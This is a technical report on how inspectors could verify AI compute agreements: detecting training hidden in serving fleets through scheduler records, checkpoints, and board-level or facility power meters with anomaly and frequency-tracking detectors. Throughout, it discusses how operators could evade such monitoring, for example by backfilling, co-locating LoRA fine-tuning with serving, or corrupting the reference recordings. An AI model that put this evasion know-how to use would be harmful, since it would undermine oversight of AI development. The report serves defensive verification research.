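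Independent groups also make it easier to use chips that are free for only part of the day. To imitate a day-night cycle, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups and temporarily raised the number to as many as 16. The extra groups cut the training time by 38% without changing the total computation, while the same extra chips cut the time for ordinary training by 20%. At a real site, the load of such a run would rise and fall as groups joined and left, so an inspector reading the site meter could mistake one long training run for a series of smaller jobs.

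## Filling quiet serving hours with training jobs

A training run that uses chips for only part of the day has to take them from other work, most obviously from serving. Operators buy enough accelerators to serve users at peak times, which leaves many of them idle at night. Backfilling means giving this idle capacity to training or other jobs that can wait. It makes better use of expensive chips, but also fills in the nightly drop in power use that an inspector might expect at a site that only serves users.

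### How far demand falls at night

Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that one platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026 in *A Year in LLM Serving*. Total demand rose until late summer and autumn and then fell, but the daily and weekly cycles lasted all year. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) shows a similar daily cycle for hosted open-weight models, with a low between 6 and 8 a.m., a peak between 3 and 4 p.m. and a second plateau in the evening.

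Power varies much less between day and night than requests do. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs that runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by making many requests to a model. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU power fell only to 80.0% of its daytime level, and utilisation fell from 74.8% to 61.4%. This is probably partly because chips holding a model ready for the next request still draw power. Automated triggers started 35.8% of the tasks, and those tasks were spread more evenly over the day than the ones people started. If automated work grows, the daily rhythm could fade even at sites that do no training.

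Demand also jumps from second to second. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at a day of Microsoft's serving traffic in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. In one five-minute window, the busiest second had 4.2 times that window's average. *DualScale* (2026) finds that traffic on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, varies strongly at every timescale from hours down to a tenth of a second. Operators keep spare chips for these bursts, so some capacity sits idle in the daytime too.

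*Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance cluster of about 4,000 serving GPUs, of which about 65% had work on average. The busiest hour used 2.2 times as many GPUs as the quietest. Meanwhile, jobs in the company's separate training cluster waited more than 3,000 seconds on average to start. If the same share (35%) of a fleet of 10,000 modern accelerators were idle, it would tie up $105 million of hardware at the $30,000 per GPU that Baker and colleagues assume.

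### How a backfilling scheduler works

In 2023, Li and colleagues published Lyra, a scheduler they built to connect the two clusters. It lent whole servers from the serving cluster to training jobs when traffic was low and took them back when traffic rose. In a simulation based on 15 days of records from 7,704 GPUs, this raised the share of GPUs in use from 52% to 66%. Lyra had to work around mismatched hardware, because ByteDance served users on weaker chips than it trained on, and only 21% of the training jobs could run on any type of GPU. This mismatch is less of an obstacle now; DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, serves its models on H800s, which are also training chips. DeepSeek says, in an account reposted by Atlas Cloud, that it uses all its nodes for serving at peak hours and moves some to research and training at night.

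A scheduler of this kind first forecasts how many chips serving will need. *WarmServe* (2025) finds that peak demand in five-minute windows follows a regular enough pattern to predict from past data. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler in production at Alibaba that estimates a range of likely demand for each customer organisation. Every five minutes it decides how many GPUs low-priority jobs may borrow, normally with a guarantee of one hour. In a simulation, replacing the forecast with the previous week's peak demand raised the average wait for a borrowed GPU from about 10 minutes to almost three hours.

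The borrowing job should save checkpoints because it may lose its chips at any time. When the GFS scheduler has to interrupt a job, it estimates the lost work as the number of GPUs multiplied by the time since the last checkpoint. A job on 64 GPUs that last saved half an hour ago would lose 32 GPU-hours. The scheduler weighs this loss against the number of jobs it would have to interrupt. At ByteDance, users decided whether their jobs saved checkpoints, and many jobs did not, so an interrupted job often had to restart from the beginning.

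Finally, the scheduler returns the chips to serving when requests rise. Cloud platforms typically give the borrower about 30 seconds' notice, according to Duan and colleagues. *TensorHub* (2026) reports that ByteDance takes back the extra workers it adds to reinforcement learning runs without notice. The serving model must then be ready before users notice the delay, but loading it from disk can take minutes.

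Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, measured the effect of this delay at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, by replaying a week of traffic to 1,100 GPUs that served rarely used models. With a restart time of four minutes, the company could lend less than 8% of the GPU-time without breaking its promises to customers. Their system instead keeps the idle model in the server's ordinary memory, from which a large model can resume serving in about 4 seconds. With a recovery time of 5 seconds, the lendable share rose to 38%. This is an upper limit, since the calculation assumes that all copies of a model fall idle together and that borrowers always have work waiting.

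| System | Evidence | Gain | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra | Simulation of 7,704 GPUs and a 64-GPU test | GPUs in use rise from 52% to 66% | About 9% of jobs in the test, at 63 seconds each |
| GFS | Production cluster of over 10,000 GPUs | Allocated share rises by up to 22.8% | Under 10% of low-priority runs |
| ModelLess | Replay of traffic to 1,100 GPUs, with handovers timed on one server | Up to 38% of GPU-time lendable | About 1 second to release a sleeping model's GPUs, 4 to wake it |

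The GFS figures need some caution. They count GPUs the scheduler has assigned to a job, whether or not the job keeps them busy, and the high-priority work they cover includes training as well as serving. The paper also gives the same date, October 2024, for the improved results and for the trace it uses to show how badly the cluster performed without GFS. It reports a financial gain of $459,715 a month, or about $44 per GPU.

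An inspector cannot assume that a site backfills. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), which describes AI work on public supercomputers, reports that the operators still reserved a fixed set of nodes for serving and were only evaluating a way to move other nodes in and out of that set. An operator that says it backfills should be able to show the inspector the scheduler that does it.

### Which jobs can use the gaps

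At Ant Group, if a model went to sleep after 60 seconds without a request, the median idle gap lasted about a minute, but gaps of more than an hour contained 59% of the idle GPU-time. Each chip had to return to serving requests about 99 times a day. A suitable training job therefore consists of small pieces that can stop and resume with little overhead.

Batch inference, which answers a large file of requests with no user waiting, fits this description well, and so does evaluation. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes evaluations of large models that could take days on one server. The developers ran them on workers that other jobs could interrupt, so the evaluations spread across the whole cluster when it was free and shrank to a single server when it was not. Fine-tuning is also a good candidate, since many fine-tuning jobs fit on one or a few servers and lose little when they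 stop.

Elastic training, in which a job can change its number of chips while it runs, can use larger gaps. Only about 5% of ByteDance's jobs were suitable, but they were large and accounted for 36% of the training cluster's resources. Lyra let each job grow and shrink within a set range, beyond which the developers would have had to retune the training settings.

### Why a large synchronous run fits poorly

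In a synchronous run, losing one server stops all the others. If a run borrowed 1,000 GPUs on 125 servers, and each server's owner independently took it back 99 times a day, the run would be interrupted every 7 seconds. If the scheduler lent out a server only after it had been idle for half an hour, each owner would take it back only 2.8 times a day, but the run would still lose a server about every four minutes. A scheduler that moves servers once in the evening and once in the morning, as DeepSeek's account suggests, would cause far fewer interruptions.

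Changing the number of machines in a training run has usually meant stopping the run and restarting it, which takes minutes according to *LiveR* (2026). In tests of *DynaTrain* (2026), adding machines interrupted training for only 1.9 seconds and removing them for 3.1 seconds. Training continued during the preparation beforehand, but this took about 40 seconds, longer than the typical notice of 30 seconds. The software also has to keep the learning process consistent. *ElasWave* (2025) does this by redistributing the data so that the total batch size and the scale of the gradients stay the same, and by preserving the sequence of random numbers that each step uses.

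Neighbouring GPUs are also not always idle at the same time. *Valve* (2026) reports that in 32% of the serving instances traced, their active periods overlapped only partly. A job that borrowed those GPUs and needed them to run in sync would repeatedly have to wait for whichever one was busy.

Slow connections limit the run further. Gao and colleagues say that serving clusters may be in separate data centres, joined to the training cluster by links of 10 to 200 gigabits per second. A model with 100 billion parameters has 200 gigabytes of gradients, at two bytes each. Sending them once would take 8 seconds on the fastest of those links and 160 seconds on the slowest, whereas a whole training step may last about a second. Lyra avoided the problem by lending servers only within one data centre. Exchanging updates less often, as DiLoCo does, would reduce the delay, but the model would learn somewhat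 less well.

### How much training spare capacity could hold

A hypothetical fleet gives a sense of scale. Assume that its accelerators and their servers draw 50 MW at full load, and that serving uses 70% of this on average. That leaves 15 MW, or about 15,000 chips of the H100 class at 1 kW each. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the same conversion when they equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. Assume also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the spare chips could perform:

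15,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about two fifths of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model. A real run would complete fewer operations, and the table shows how quickly the total falls under illustrative assumptions.

| Assumption | Chips | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The run uses all 15 MW throughout | 15,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
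| The operator keeps 5 MW free for bursts | 10,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| As above, with 10% of the time lost to interruptions and the speed halved by slow links | 10,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The run cannot change size, and serving peaks at 95% of capacity | 2,500 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

A training run's ability to change size makes the largest difference. The fleet has 15 MW to spare on average but only 2.5 MW at peak serving demand, and a run of fixed size has to fit within that 2.5 MW. The example also assumes that unused power means unused chips. If the serving software spreads a light load over the whole fleet, no chip is free until the scheduler moves the requests onto fewer chips.

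Reinforcement learning avoids several of these limits. The workers that generate answers don't exchange gradients, so if one drops out, the run loses only that worker's unfinished answers. In tests by Gao and colleagues, generating answers took more than 70% of the training time. Each worker needs the updated model after every step, and copying a large model between clusters took up to 145 seconds. The researchers cut this to under 20 seconds, even on a 20-gigabit link, by sending only the parameters that had changed. Borrowed serving chips could therefore do most of the computing for a large run while the learner, which updates the model, is in another building. An agreement that counted only the learner's computation would miss most of the computing in such a run.

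### What happens to the day-night cue

High utilisation at night used to suggest training, because users were asleep. At a site that backfills, the load could equally be batch inference, evaluation or fine-tuning that an agreement allows. A site also needs little extra work to keep its power draw flat through the night. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, other jobs drawing a fifth of the daytime power would have filled the whole nightly drop.

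A clear day-night rhythm no longer shows that a site only serves users, either. If serving varies between 15 and 30 MW and a training run draws a steady 20 MW alongside it, the total still rises and falls every day, between 35 and 50 MW. Training power may also vary with the time of day. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a London trial in which software slowed the flexible jobs on 96 GPUs when the grid was under strain, cutting the cluster's power by about 30% within 40 seconds. If an operator did this to training jobs every evening, their power use would have a daily rhythm for a legitimate reason.

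Some chips change roles within a single job. In *TIDE* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning, GPUs begin each step by generating answers and move to training as the generation work runs out. An inspector who saw chips alternate between generation and training could not conclude that the operator was filling gaps in demand for a public service.

### Records that could replace it

Backfilling depends on detailed records. An inspector who could trust these records could learn much more from them than from the shape of the power curve.

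| Record | What it could show | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Which job held which chips, and when it lost them | The operator |
| Checkpoints | How far a training job had progressed at a given time | Whoever runs the job, usually on the operator's storage |
| Request log | The length, time, model and serving instance of each request | The operator |
| Customers' own usage records | Whether the logged requests came from real users | The customers |
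| Energy at the grid connection | The total energy that all the work used | The grid company, or the verifier if it has its own meter |

Checkpoints are the hardest of the operator's records to fake. Koopmanschap and Barten list rerunning declared workloads among the measures a monitored site could face. A verifier could take two successive checkpoints and the data used between them, rerun the training from the first, and check whether it produces the second. A job that has lost its chips many times should have many checkpoints, and their times should match the scheduler's log. These checks do not reveal a job whose checkpoints the operator hides.

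The verifier could also compare the requests a site served with the energy it used, but this test would fail badly if it assumed that every request takes the same energy. In the data from Zheng and colleagues, that assumption predicts that the GPUs would draw 17.6% of their daytime power at night, but they drew 80.0%. The test would therefore attribute more than three quarters of the night's energy to undeclared work, although nobody has alleged any at that platform.

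Counting tokens would be better, and the request log that Nixon and colleagues published has the necessary fields. It records each request's input and output tokens and how many of the input tokens the system had already processed and stored. Stored tokens need little new computation, and they made up 98.1% of the input for the median request on the agent platform. Even an accurate count could include training, because reinforcement learning also produces requests. At Ant Group, all inference traffic enters through one gateway that the company runs, so the verifier would need customers' records to tell which answers reached a user.

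Because the scheduler can clear borrowed chips quickly, inspectors could also choose a night at random, ask the operator to evict every low-priority job for an hour, and compare the remaining power draw with the tokens served in that hour. An honest site would lose an hour of deferrable work. An operator could still protect a hidden run by labelling it as serving, but would then have to fake user requests in the log or leave the run's energy use unexplained.

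## Running training and serving on the same accelerator

The schedulers at ByteDance and Alibaba lend out GPUs that serving does not need, but a GPU that is serving users also has capacity to spare. Operators run several copies of a model, called replicas, and add or remove them as demand changes. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim et al., 2026) reports that starting a replica can take minutes, while the memory a replica needs for its users' requests can more than triple within ten seconds. Each replica therefore needs spare capacity for sudden demand. One production system the paper cites aims by default to keep its GPUs only 60% busy.

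If an operator fills that slack with training, both jobs draw power through the same supply cable. A board-level probe is on the chip side of nearly all energy storage, so storage cannot keep a job out of its readings. But the probe still measures the combined power of the two jobs, because they share the chip.

### Three ways to share a GPU

The simplest method is time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Concepts*, part of its guide to GPU partitioning, each program has its own memory address space and the GPU schedules it separately. Taking turns helps only if the chip would otherwise be idle. Sharing a fully used GPU cannot produce answers any faster, according to slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2021).

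NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once on one GPU. The programs have separate address spaces but compete for the same processing blocks, caches and memory bandwidth. An operator can cap the share of processing blocks each program uses, but this does not reserve any blocks for that program. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that a fatal error in one program forces every program on that GPU to exit, so a training job could bring down the service running beside it.

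Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into as many as seven partitions. Each has its own processing blocks and its own path through the cache and memory controllers, so work in one partition cannot slow another, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature. On an A100, an operator could give serving four sevenths of the processing blocks and training the other three sevenths, with half the memory each. NVIDIA offers MIG on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. An operator can change the partitions only while they are idle, so MIG cannot adjust to demand from second to second.

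An inspector can learn very little about sharing from the standard utilisation counter. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel was running. If a serving program keeps a kernel running continuously, the counter reads 100%, and it still reads 100% after a training program starts on the same accelerator. MPS also makes it harder to tell which program did the work, because monitoring tools attribute all of it to the MPS server process. NVIDIA's control tool can list the individual programs, but the operator runs that tool.

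| Method | What stays separate | What the jobs share | Power reading for the whole board | Utilisation reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Address spaces, and each job's turn on the chip | Memory capacity, and all other hardware in turn | One job's pattern, then the other's, which a slow sensor blends | Share of time that either job ran |
| MPS | Address spaces | Processing blocks, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth | Both jobs at once | Share of time that either job ran |
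| MIG | Processing blocks, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth | The board and its power supply | Both jobs at once | A separate reading for each partition |

Even with MIG, the chip reports power only as a total. In *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025) tried to divide that total among the partitions so that cloud companies could account for each customer's emissions. In their initial tests, two programs that used different types of arithmetic unit drew less power together than the sum of what each should have drawn alone. The gap was smaller when both used the same type. So a verifier who knew how much power the declared serving should take could not find the power used for training just by subtracting that amount from the total.

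Vamja and colleagues also found that no single power model worked well for very different workloads. Their estimates relied on utilisation readings from the partitions, which a verifier, unlike a cloud company, cannot trust.

### Fine-tuning in the gaps between requests

Fine-tuning and serving run well together on one accelerator because token generation is limited mostly by memory speed and fine-tuning mostly by arithmetic speed. Orion, an early system for sharing a GPU, exploits this difference by intercepting each kernel before it runs and classifying it as limited by arithmetic or by memory. *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (2026) notes that this classification requires extensive, resource-intensive measurements in advance.

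Later systems are designed for language models and for one type of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where a layer of the model would compute Wx from its input x, the adapted layer computes

Wx + BAx

W is the layer's original matrix, with d × k numbers, and A and B are two thin matrices with r × (d + k) numbers in total. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W has 16.8 million numbers and the adapter, made up of A and B, has 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. Training changes only the adapter, so serving and fine-tuning can share one copy of the original model in the chip's memory. Adapters of this general kind are already widespread. Yang and colleagues counted 256,295 of them on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models.

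*FlexLLM* (Miao, Oliaro and colleagues, 2024) was the first to run serving and fine-tuning in the same pass through the model. In its example, one serving step takes 50 milliseconds and one fine-tuning step takes 1,500, so users would notice the delay at once if the system ran them together unchanged. To avoid this, FlexLLM splits the fine-tuning text into small groups of tokens and adds as many to each serving step as its latency target allows.

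*DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds each training example whole to the serving batch, as a request that needs no reply. This works because the forward pass of fine-tuning uses the same computation as reading a user's prompt. DeltaServe first predicts how much the example would delay users and admits it only if every request would still meet its deadline. The backward pass runs as a separate program under MPS. After each layer of the model, it checks for new prompts and, if any have arrived, pauses until the chip has processed them.

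MOLT addresses the memory shortage. The forward pass stores intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. For a model with 24 billion parameters, a single training example of 1,024 tokens took up 15.8 GiB, while an H100 serving that model had only 20 to 31 GiB free. An earlier system, SIRIUS, frees memory by abandoning the current fine-tuning step and restarting it with fewer examples. MOLT instead discards some activations and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them, so the step continues.

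| System | Test | Serving latency | Fine-tuning throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexLLM | 70-billion-parameter model on four A100s | Remained low, according to its developers | Over 80% of its peak under heavy serving |
| DeltaServe | 8-billion-parameter model on four A100s, with 20 minutes of production traffic | Met its targets of 400 ms for the first token and 120 ms for each later one | 2.9 times that of LLMStation, and 40% more than with one GPU reserved for fine-tuning |
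| MOLT | Models of 24 to 70 billion parameters on H100s and B200s | Met its targets at least 99.7% of the time | 1.9 to 3.3 times that of SIRIUS |

Each team compared its system with a different baseline, so the multiples are not comparable. LLMStation, the baseline for DeltaServe, met its latency targets only 85% of the time. Still, all three results indicate that a busy serving chip can do a useful amount of fine-tuning without its users noticing.

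This kind of fine-tuning makes two of the usual signs of training harder for an inspector to detect. DeltaServe pauses the backward pass whenever prompts arrive, so the timing of the backward pass depends on user demand instead of a regular cycle. The optimiser update should also be much fainter, because the number of parameters it changes is less than 1% of the number in the original model.

A large training run would gain much less from sharing. Full training needs a gradient for every parameter. At two bytes each, the gradients alone would occupy 48 GB (about 45 GiB) for the 24-billion-parameter model, more than the free memory on the H100. An operator could spread them over many chips, but those chips would have to exchange data constantly, and their network traffic could interfere with serving.

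The amount of computation is also modest. In a test with short bursts of requests, DeltaServe processed 1,797 fine-tuning tokens per second on four A100s. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would process 11.6 trillion tokens in 30 days. By a common rule of thumb, full training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 5.6 × 10²³ operations for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on that many tokens. This is roughly 1.5% of what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model, and LoRA needs fewer operations than full training. Newer chips would do more, but a hidden run as large as Meta's would still need a very large serving fleet or a lot of time.

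### Checking a chip against its declared work

Kimpson tested whether a board-level probe can reveal training on a chip that is supposed to be serving. The test used Scher and Thiergart's signature check, which compares the probe's readings with recordings of permitted work. Unlike a classifier trained on labelled examples, the check needs no examples of prohibited work.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs on one H200, using a probe clamped around its supply cable. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. The hidden work was training, disguised in five ways: alternating it with serving, keeping both programs on the chip together, making the step timing irregular, adding padding and lowering the power limit.

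The check works as follows:

1. It cuts the recording into windows of five seconds and describes each window with 25 numbers. These capture the shape of the current's fluctuations but not their overall size, so a hidden job cannot pass simply by drawing the right amount of power.
2. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns from windows of declared work alone. It divides the data at random again and again, and gives a high score to any window that it can separate from the rest in a few divisions.
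3. A second set of declared recordings determines the threshold. It lies at the 95th percentile of their scores, so 5% of those permitted windows exceed it.
4. In continuous monitoring, a new window begins every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row fall below it.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained at least one complete optimiser step of hidden training. To test continuous monitoring, Kimpson placed 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared serving. The recording cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

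In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated tokens for less than half an hour. There were no alarms while it generated tokens, but with so little data the true rate during that work could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 GPUs, each with a monitor like this, would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a stricter rule or a way to combine evidence from many chips.

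An alarm also does not necessarily mean that anyone was training a model. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it scored that work about the same as training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which may have an innocent explanation.

The margin between permitted and hidden work was small. In the hidden run that most resembled serving, the lowest score was 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629. A few windows of permitted token generation scored above 0.658. An operator who could see the detector's scores might be able to adjust the training to close the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

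Kimpson's experiments had other limits. The model had only 168 million parameters and ran on a single GPU, whereas a large run uses thousands of GPUs that exchange data. The continuous test contained only training that alternated with serving. For the runs in which both programs stayed on the chip, Kimpson scored each window separately, and the programs took turns through time-slicing. The results therefore do not show whether the check would work under MPS or MIG, or on a system like DeltaServe that puts training examples into the serving batch. The recordings also left out a diluted form of LoRA, which had been the hardest disguise to detect in earlier studies.

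### Why the verifier must control the recordings

The signature check depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work used to train it and set its threshold. Inspectors would soon notice some faults in the reference. When Kimpson left all idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

Other faults give no warning. The threshold can end up so high that nothing exceeds it if the reference is incomplete or was made while the operator was secretly training. In one such case, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so on honest work it looked even better than the monitor with the complete reference.

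Inspectors can test for a faulty monitor by having the chip run known training. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the faulty one flagged only 0.17%. But ordinary training is easy to detect, and Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor could still catch it while missing training disguised as serving. The test jobs therefore need to resemble permitted work as closely as the disguised training that worries inspectors.

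The inspectors also have to make sure the operator cannot train anything while they record, which probably means being present and controlling what the chip runs. One visit may not be enough, because in a smaller exploratory test, a reference made from a few minutes of token generation flagged 29% of the token generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. With recordings from several days, the signature of token generation stayed stable over the five days of the study.

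Every declared workload needs its own recordings. When the reference recordings left out prompt reading, the check flagged all of it, even though it is part of ordinary serving. A commercial site may serve dozens of models and update them often, and Kimpson did not test how the work of recording grows with the number of declared jobs. Power smoothing could add to that work, because a power floor or filler kernel changes the current that a chip draws. Inspectors would probably need new recordings whenever the operator changed those settings. Kimpson also used the same GPU for the recordings and the later monitoring, so the experiment did not test Baker and colleagues' idea of recording on the verifier's own chips.

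### When the declaration permits fine-tuning

So far we have assumed that any training on the chip is a violation. An agreement aimed only at very large runs would probably allow fine-tuning, and an operator using a system like DeltaServe would declare it. The inspectors would then have to include fine-tuning in the reference, or it would constantly set off the alarm.

Kimpson's tests of corrupted references indicate what would happen next, although they were meant to represent cheating. Once the recordings that the algorithm learned from included enough ordinary training, the check stopped flagging a separate run of full fine-tuning, but it still flagged every window of a LoRA run. Different types of training may therefore have different signatures, and a check that permits LoRA might still catch full training. This last possibility is untested because the added recordings did not isolate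 LoRA.

Even a check that identified every type of training perfectly would not measure how much of that training belonged to a single run. Thousands of chips could each be training a separate adapter for a different customer, or they could all be training one model with the same kind of step. The current in each supply cable might look the same in both cases, though only the second might break the agreement. A verifier would need evidence from outside the chip, such as network traffic or checkpoints, to tell them apart.

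A verifier could rerun a sample of the declared fine-tuning jobs from their checkpoints, which would take little storage because adapters are small. Systems that fit training around user requests would make this harder, because the verifier would also need a record of which examples the chip processed and in what order. Kimpson notes that a verifier who can rerun the declared work can use power draw to set a much tighter limit on hidden computation.

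Alternatively, an agreement could require operators to fine-tune on separate chips. The reference for the serving chips would then contain no training, so any training on them would again count as undeclared work. However, honest operators would be able to do less fine-tuning on the same hardware. Chen and colleagues compared the two arrangements on the same four GPUs with production traffic, and reserving one GPU for fine-tuning gave 28% less fine-tuning than sharing all four. MIG partitions could be a compromise, with fine-tuning confined to a fixed part of each chip. But a probe on the supply cable would still record both partitions together, and the verifier would have to trust the operator's software about where the boundary lay.

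## Where to put the meter when the load is smoothed

A probe on every accelerator's supply cable would be closer to the chip than any battery, but Meta's site with 83,000 GPUs would need 83,000 of them. Meters further up the power path are fewer and easier to guard, but each one measures the combined power of more equipment, and more energy storage may lie between it and the chips.

Moving the meter helps only when a battery or capacitor smooths the load. Storage smooths the power only upstream of itself, so a meter between it and the chip can still record the dips. A filler kernel or power floor changes what the chip itself draws, which Song and colleagues describe as smoothing at the "computational origin", so no meter on the path can record the original dips.

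### From the grid connection to the board

Meta's 150 MW site has five buildings, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. Each building has four data halls, and each hall has three main switchboards, so the site has 60. Smaller switchboards divide the power further and feed panels rated at up to 197.5 kW. Meta budgets 49.2 kW for a rack of 36 GPUs, so a panel can feed about four racks.

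The table shows what a verifier would measure at each point if one synchronous job used every GPU. It assumes that each GPU draws 1,020 W while computing and 30% less while communicating, with no smoothing.

| Metering point | Meters needed | What one meter sums | Storage that may lie between it and the chips | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One or a few | Every job, plus cooling, networks and support servers | Any on the site | 25 MW of 150 MW |
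| Main switchboard | 60 | About 1,400 GPUs, plus some cooling and support equipment | Storage in the rows and racks | 0.4 MW of 2.5 MW |
| Panel | About 600 | Up to about 144 GPUs in four racks | Storage at or in the racks | 44 kW of 197 kW |
| Rack input | About 2,300 | 36 GPUs, plus processors, fans and switches | Batteries and capacitors in the rack | 11 kW of 49 kW |
| Board | 83,000 | One GPU | Capacitors on the board and chip | 0.3 kW of 1 kW |

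A meter higher up the power supply covers more equipment, so a job's power swing is a smaller share of the total. This does little harm to detection because most of the added equipment draws steady power. Other computing jobs interfere more because their power also fluctuates. Meta's 150 MW site is part of a planned 1 GW cluster, so a shared grid meter could combine the power of many more jobs than a meter at one site would.

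A grid company may own the meter at the connection point, but Meta controls the sensors inside the site. Its monitoring system polls critical equipment every three seconds at best. The power supplies in the racks consistently read higher than the panel sensors, and Meta's engineers treat the panel sensors as more accurate. Meta corrects for this by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings from the supplies. An inspector looking for hidden cables by comparing the panel reading with the sum of the uncorrected rack readings could miss a small unmetered load, because the racks would appear to use more power than the panel delivered.

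Meta also connected an oscilloscope to a rack's input, which gave fast and accurate readings, but its engineers considered this too intrusive to repeat across the site. A verifier wanting a similar measurement would need a permanent sensor that did not interrupt the rack's supply, such as a clamp around the cable.

Meta's Catalina rack, the type used at this site, already includes a battery backup unit (Meta, 2024). *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) gives a limit of 5.5 kW for each power supply or battery module. Neither source describes the batteries as smoothing the load, and Meta's need for filler suggests that they did not smooth it adequately. An inspector metering the rack's input would still need to know what the batteries could do.

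### A detector that follows a drifting beat

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's October 2026 study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tests whether a meter for a whole facility could detect training. The researchers had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. In the simulation, a large training run takes 90% of the AI load, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. At the comparison site, serving takes the place of the large run.

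Because a real run's cadence drifts, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, known as Viterbi tracking, that can follow a tone as its pitch changes:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. For every frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It divides each result by the frame's median and takes the natural logarithm. A frequency 20 times as strong as the median scores 3.0.
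3. It looks for the path through the frames that collects the highest score. The path may change frequency, but each step of 0.0625 Hz costs one point.
4. It divides the total by the number of frames and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, the score is

V = (1/N) × [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency step chosen in frame j, L is the logarithm from the second step, and λ is the penalty, set to 1.

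There are too many possible paths to check one by one, so the algorithm keeps only the best path to each frequency as it moves from frame to frame. Random fluctuations produce short bright patches, but a path loses points when it jumps between them. A path following a beat 20 times as strong as the median would still gain about two points per frame, even if the beat moved by one step in every frame. In one example, serving scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

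Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute recordings without the large run. The tracker detected every undisguised run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A conventional fixed-frequency detector caught 98% with no drift but only 23% at 0.4 Hz. The tracker's detection rate was always within 4 percentage points of an approximate upper limit, which the researchers calculated using knowledge of the simulation that a real verifier would lack.

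Each false-alarm threshold came from only 200 simulated recordings, so the true false-alarm rate could be two or three times as high. A real site would also need its own threshold. The verifier could set it from recordings known to contain no training, but it would have to trust those recordings, a problem it also faces with the reference recordings for the board-level check. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead generate artificial comparison data from each recording.

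A 1% rate means about three false alarms a day at a single meter. To avoid this, the test combines the recordings over time. Each five-minute score gets a value p, roughly the share of 5,000 scores from recordings without training that are at least as high. The test multiplies the values of 1/(2√p) and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A score higher than all 5,000 contributes a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise an alarm. An ordinary score makes the product smaller.

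In theory, this keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long the verifier watches, provided false alarms in separate recordings are independent. Of 2,000 simulated sites without training, 3 triggered a false alarm within a day, which is consistent with that limit. If every meter had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 60 switchboard meters would produce 0.06 false alarms on average, and 2,300 rack meters would produce about two.

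### What the meter has to record

The tracker needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it detected only 33% of runs. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32%, even when the meter took 20 readings a second.

A long average erases a beat because it combines the high and low parts of the cycle. Averaging a beat of frequency f over a time τ leaves a fraction |sin(πfτ)| / (πfτ) of its swing. At 1 Hz, a half-second average leaves 64% of the swing, and a one-second average leaves nothing because it covers one complete cycle.

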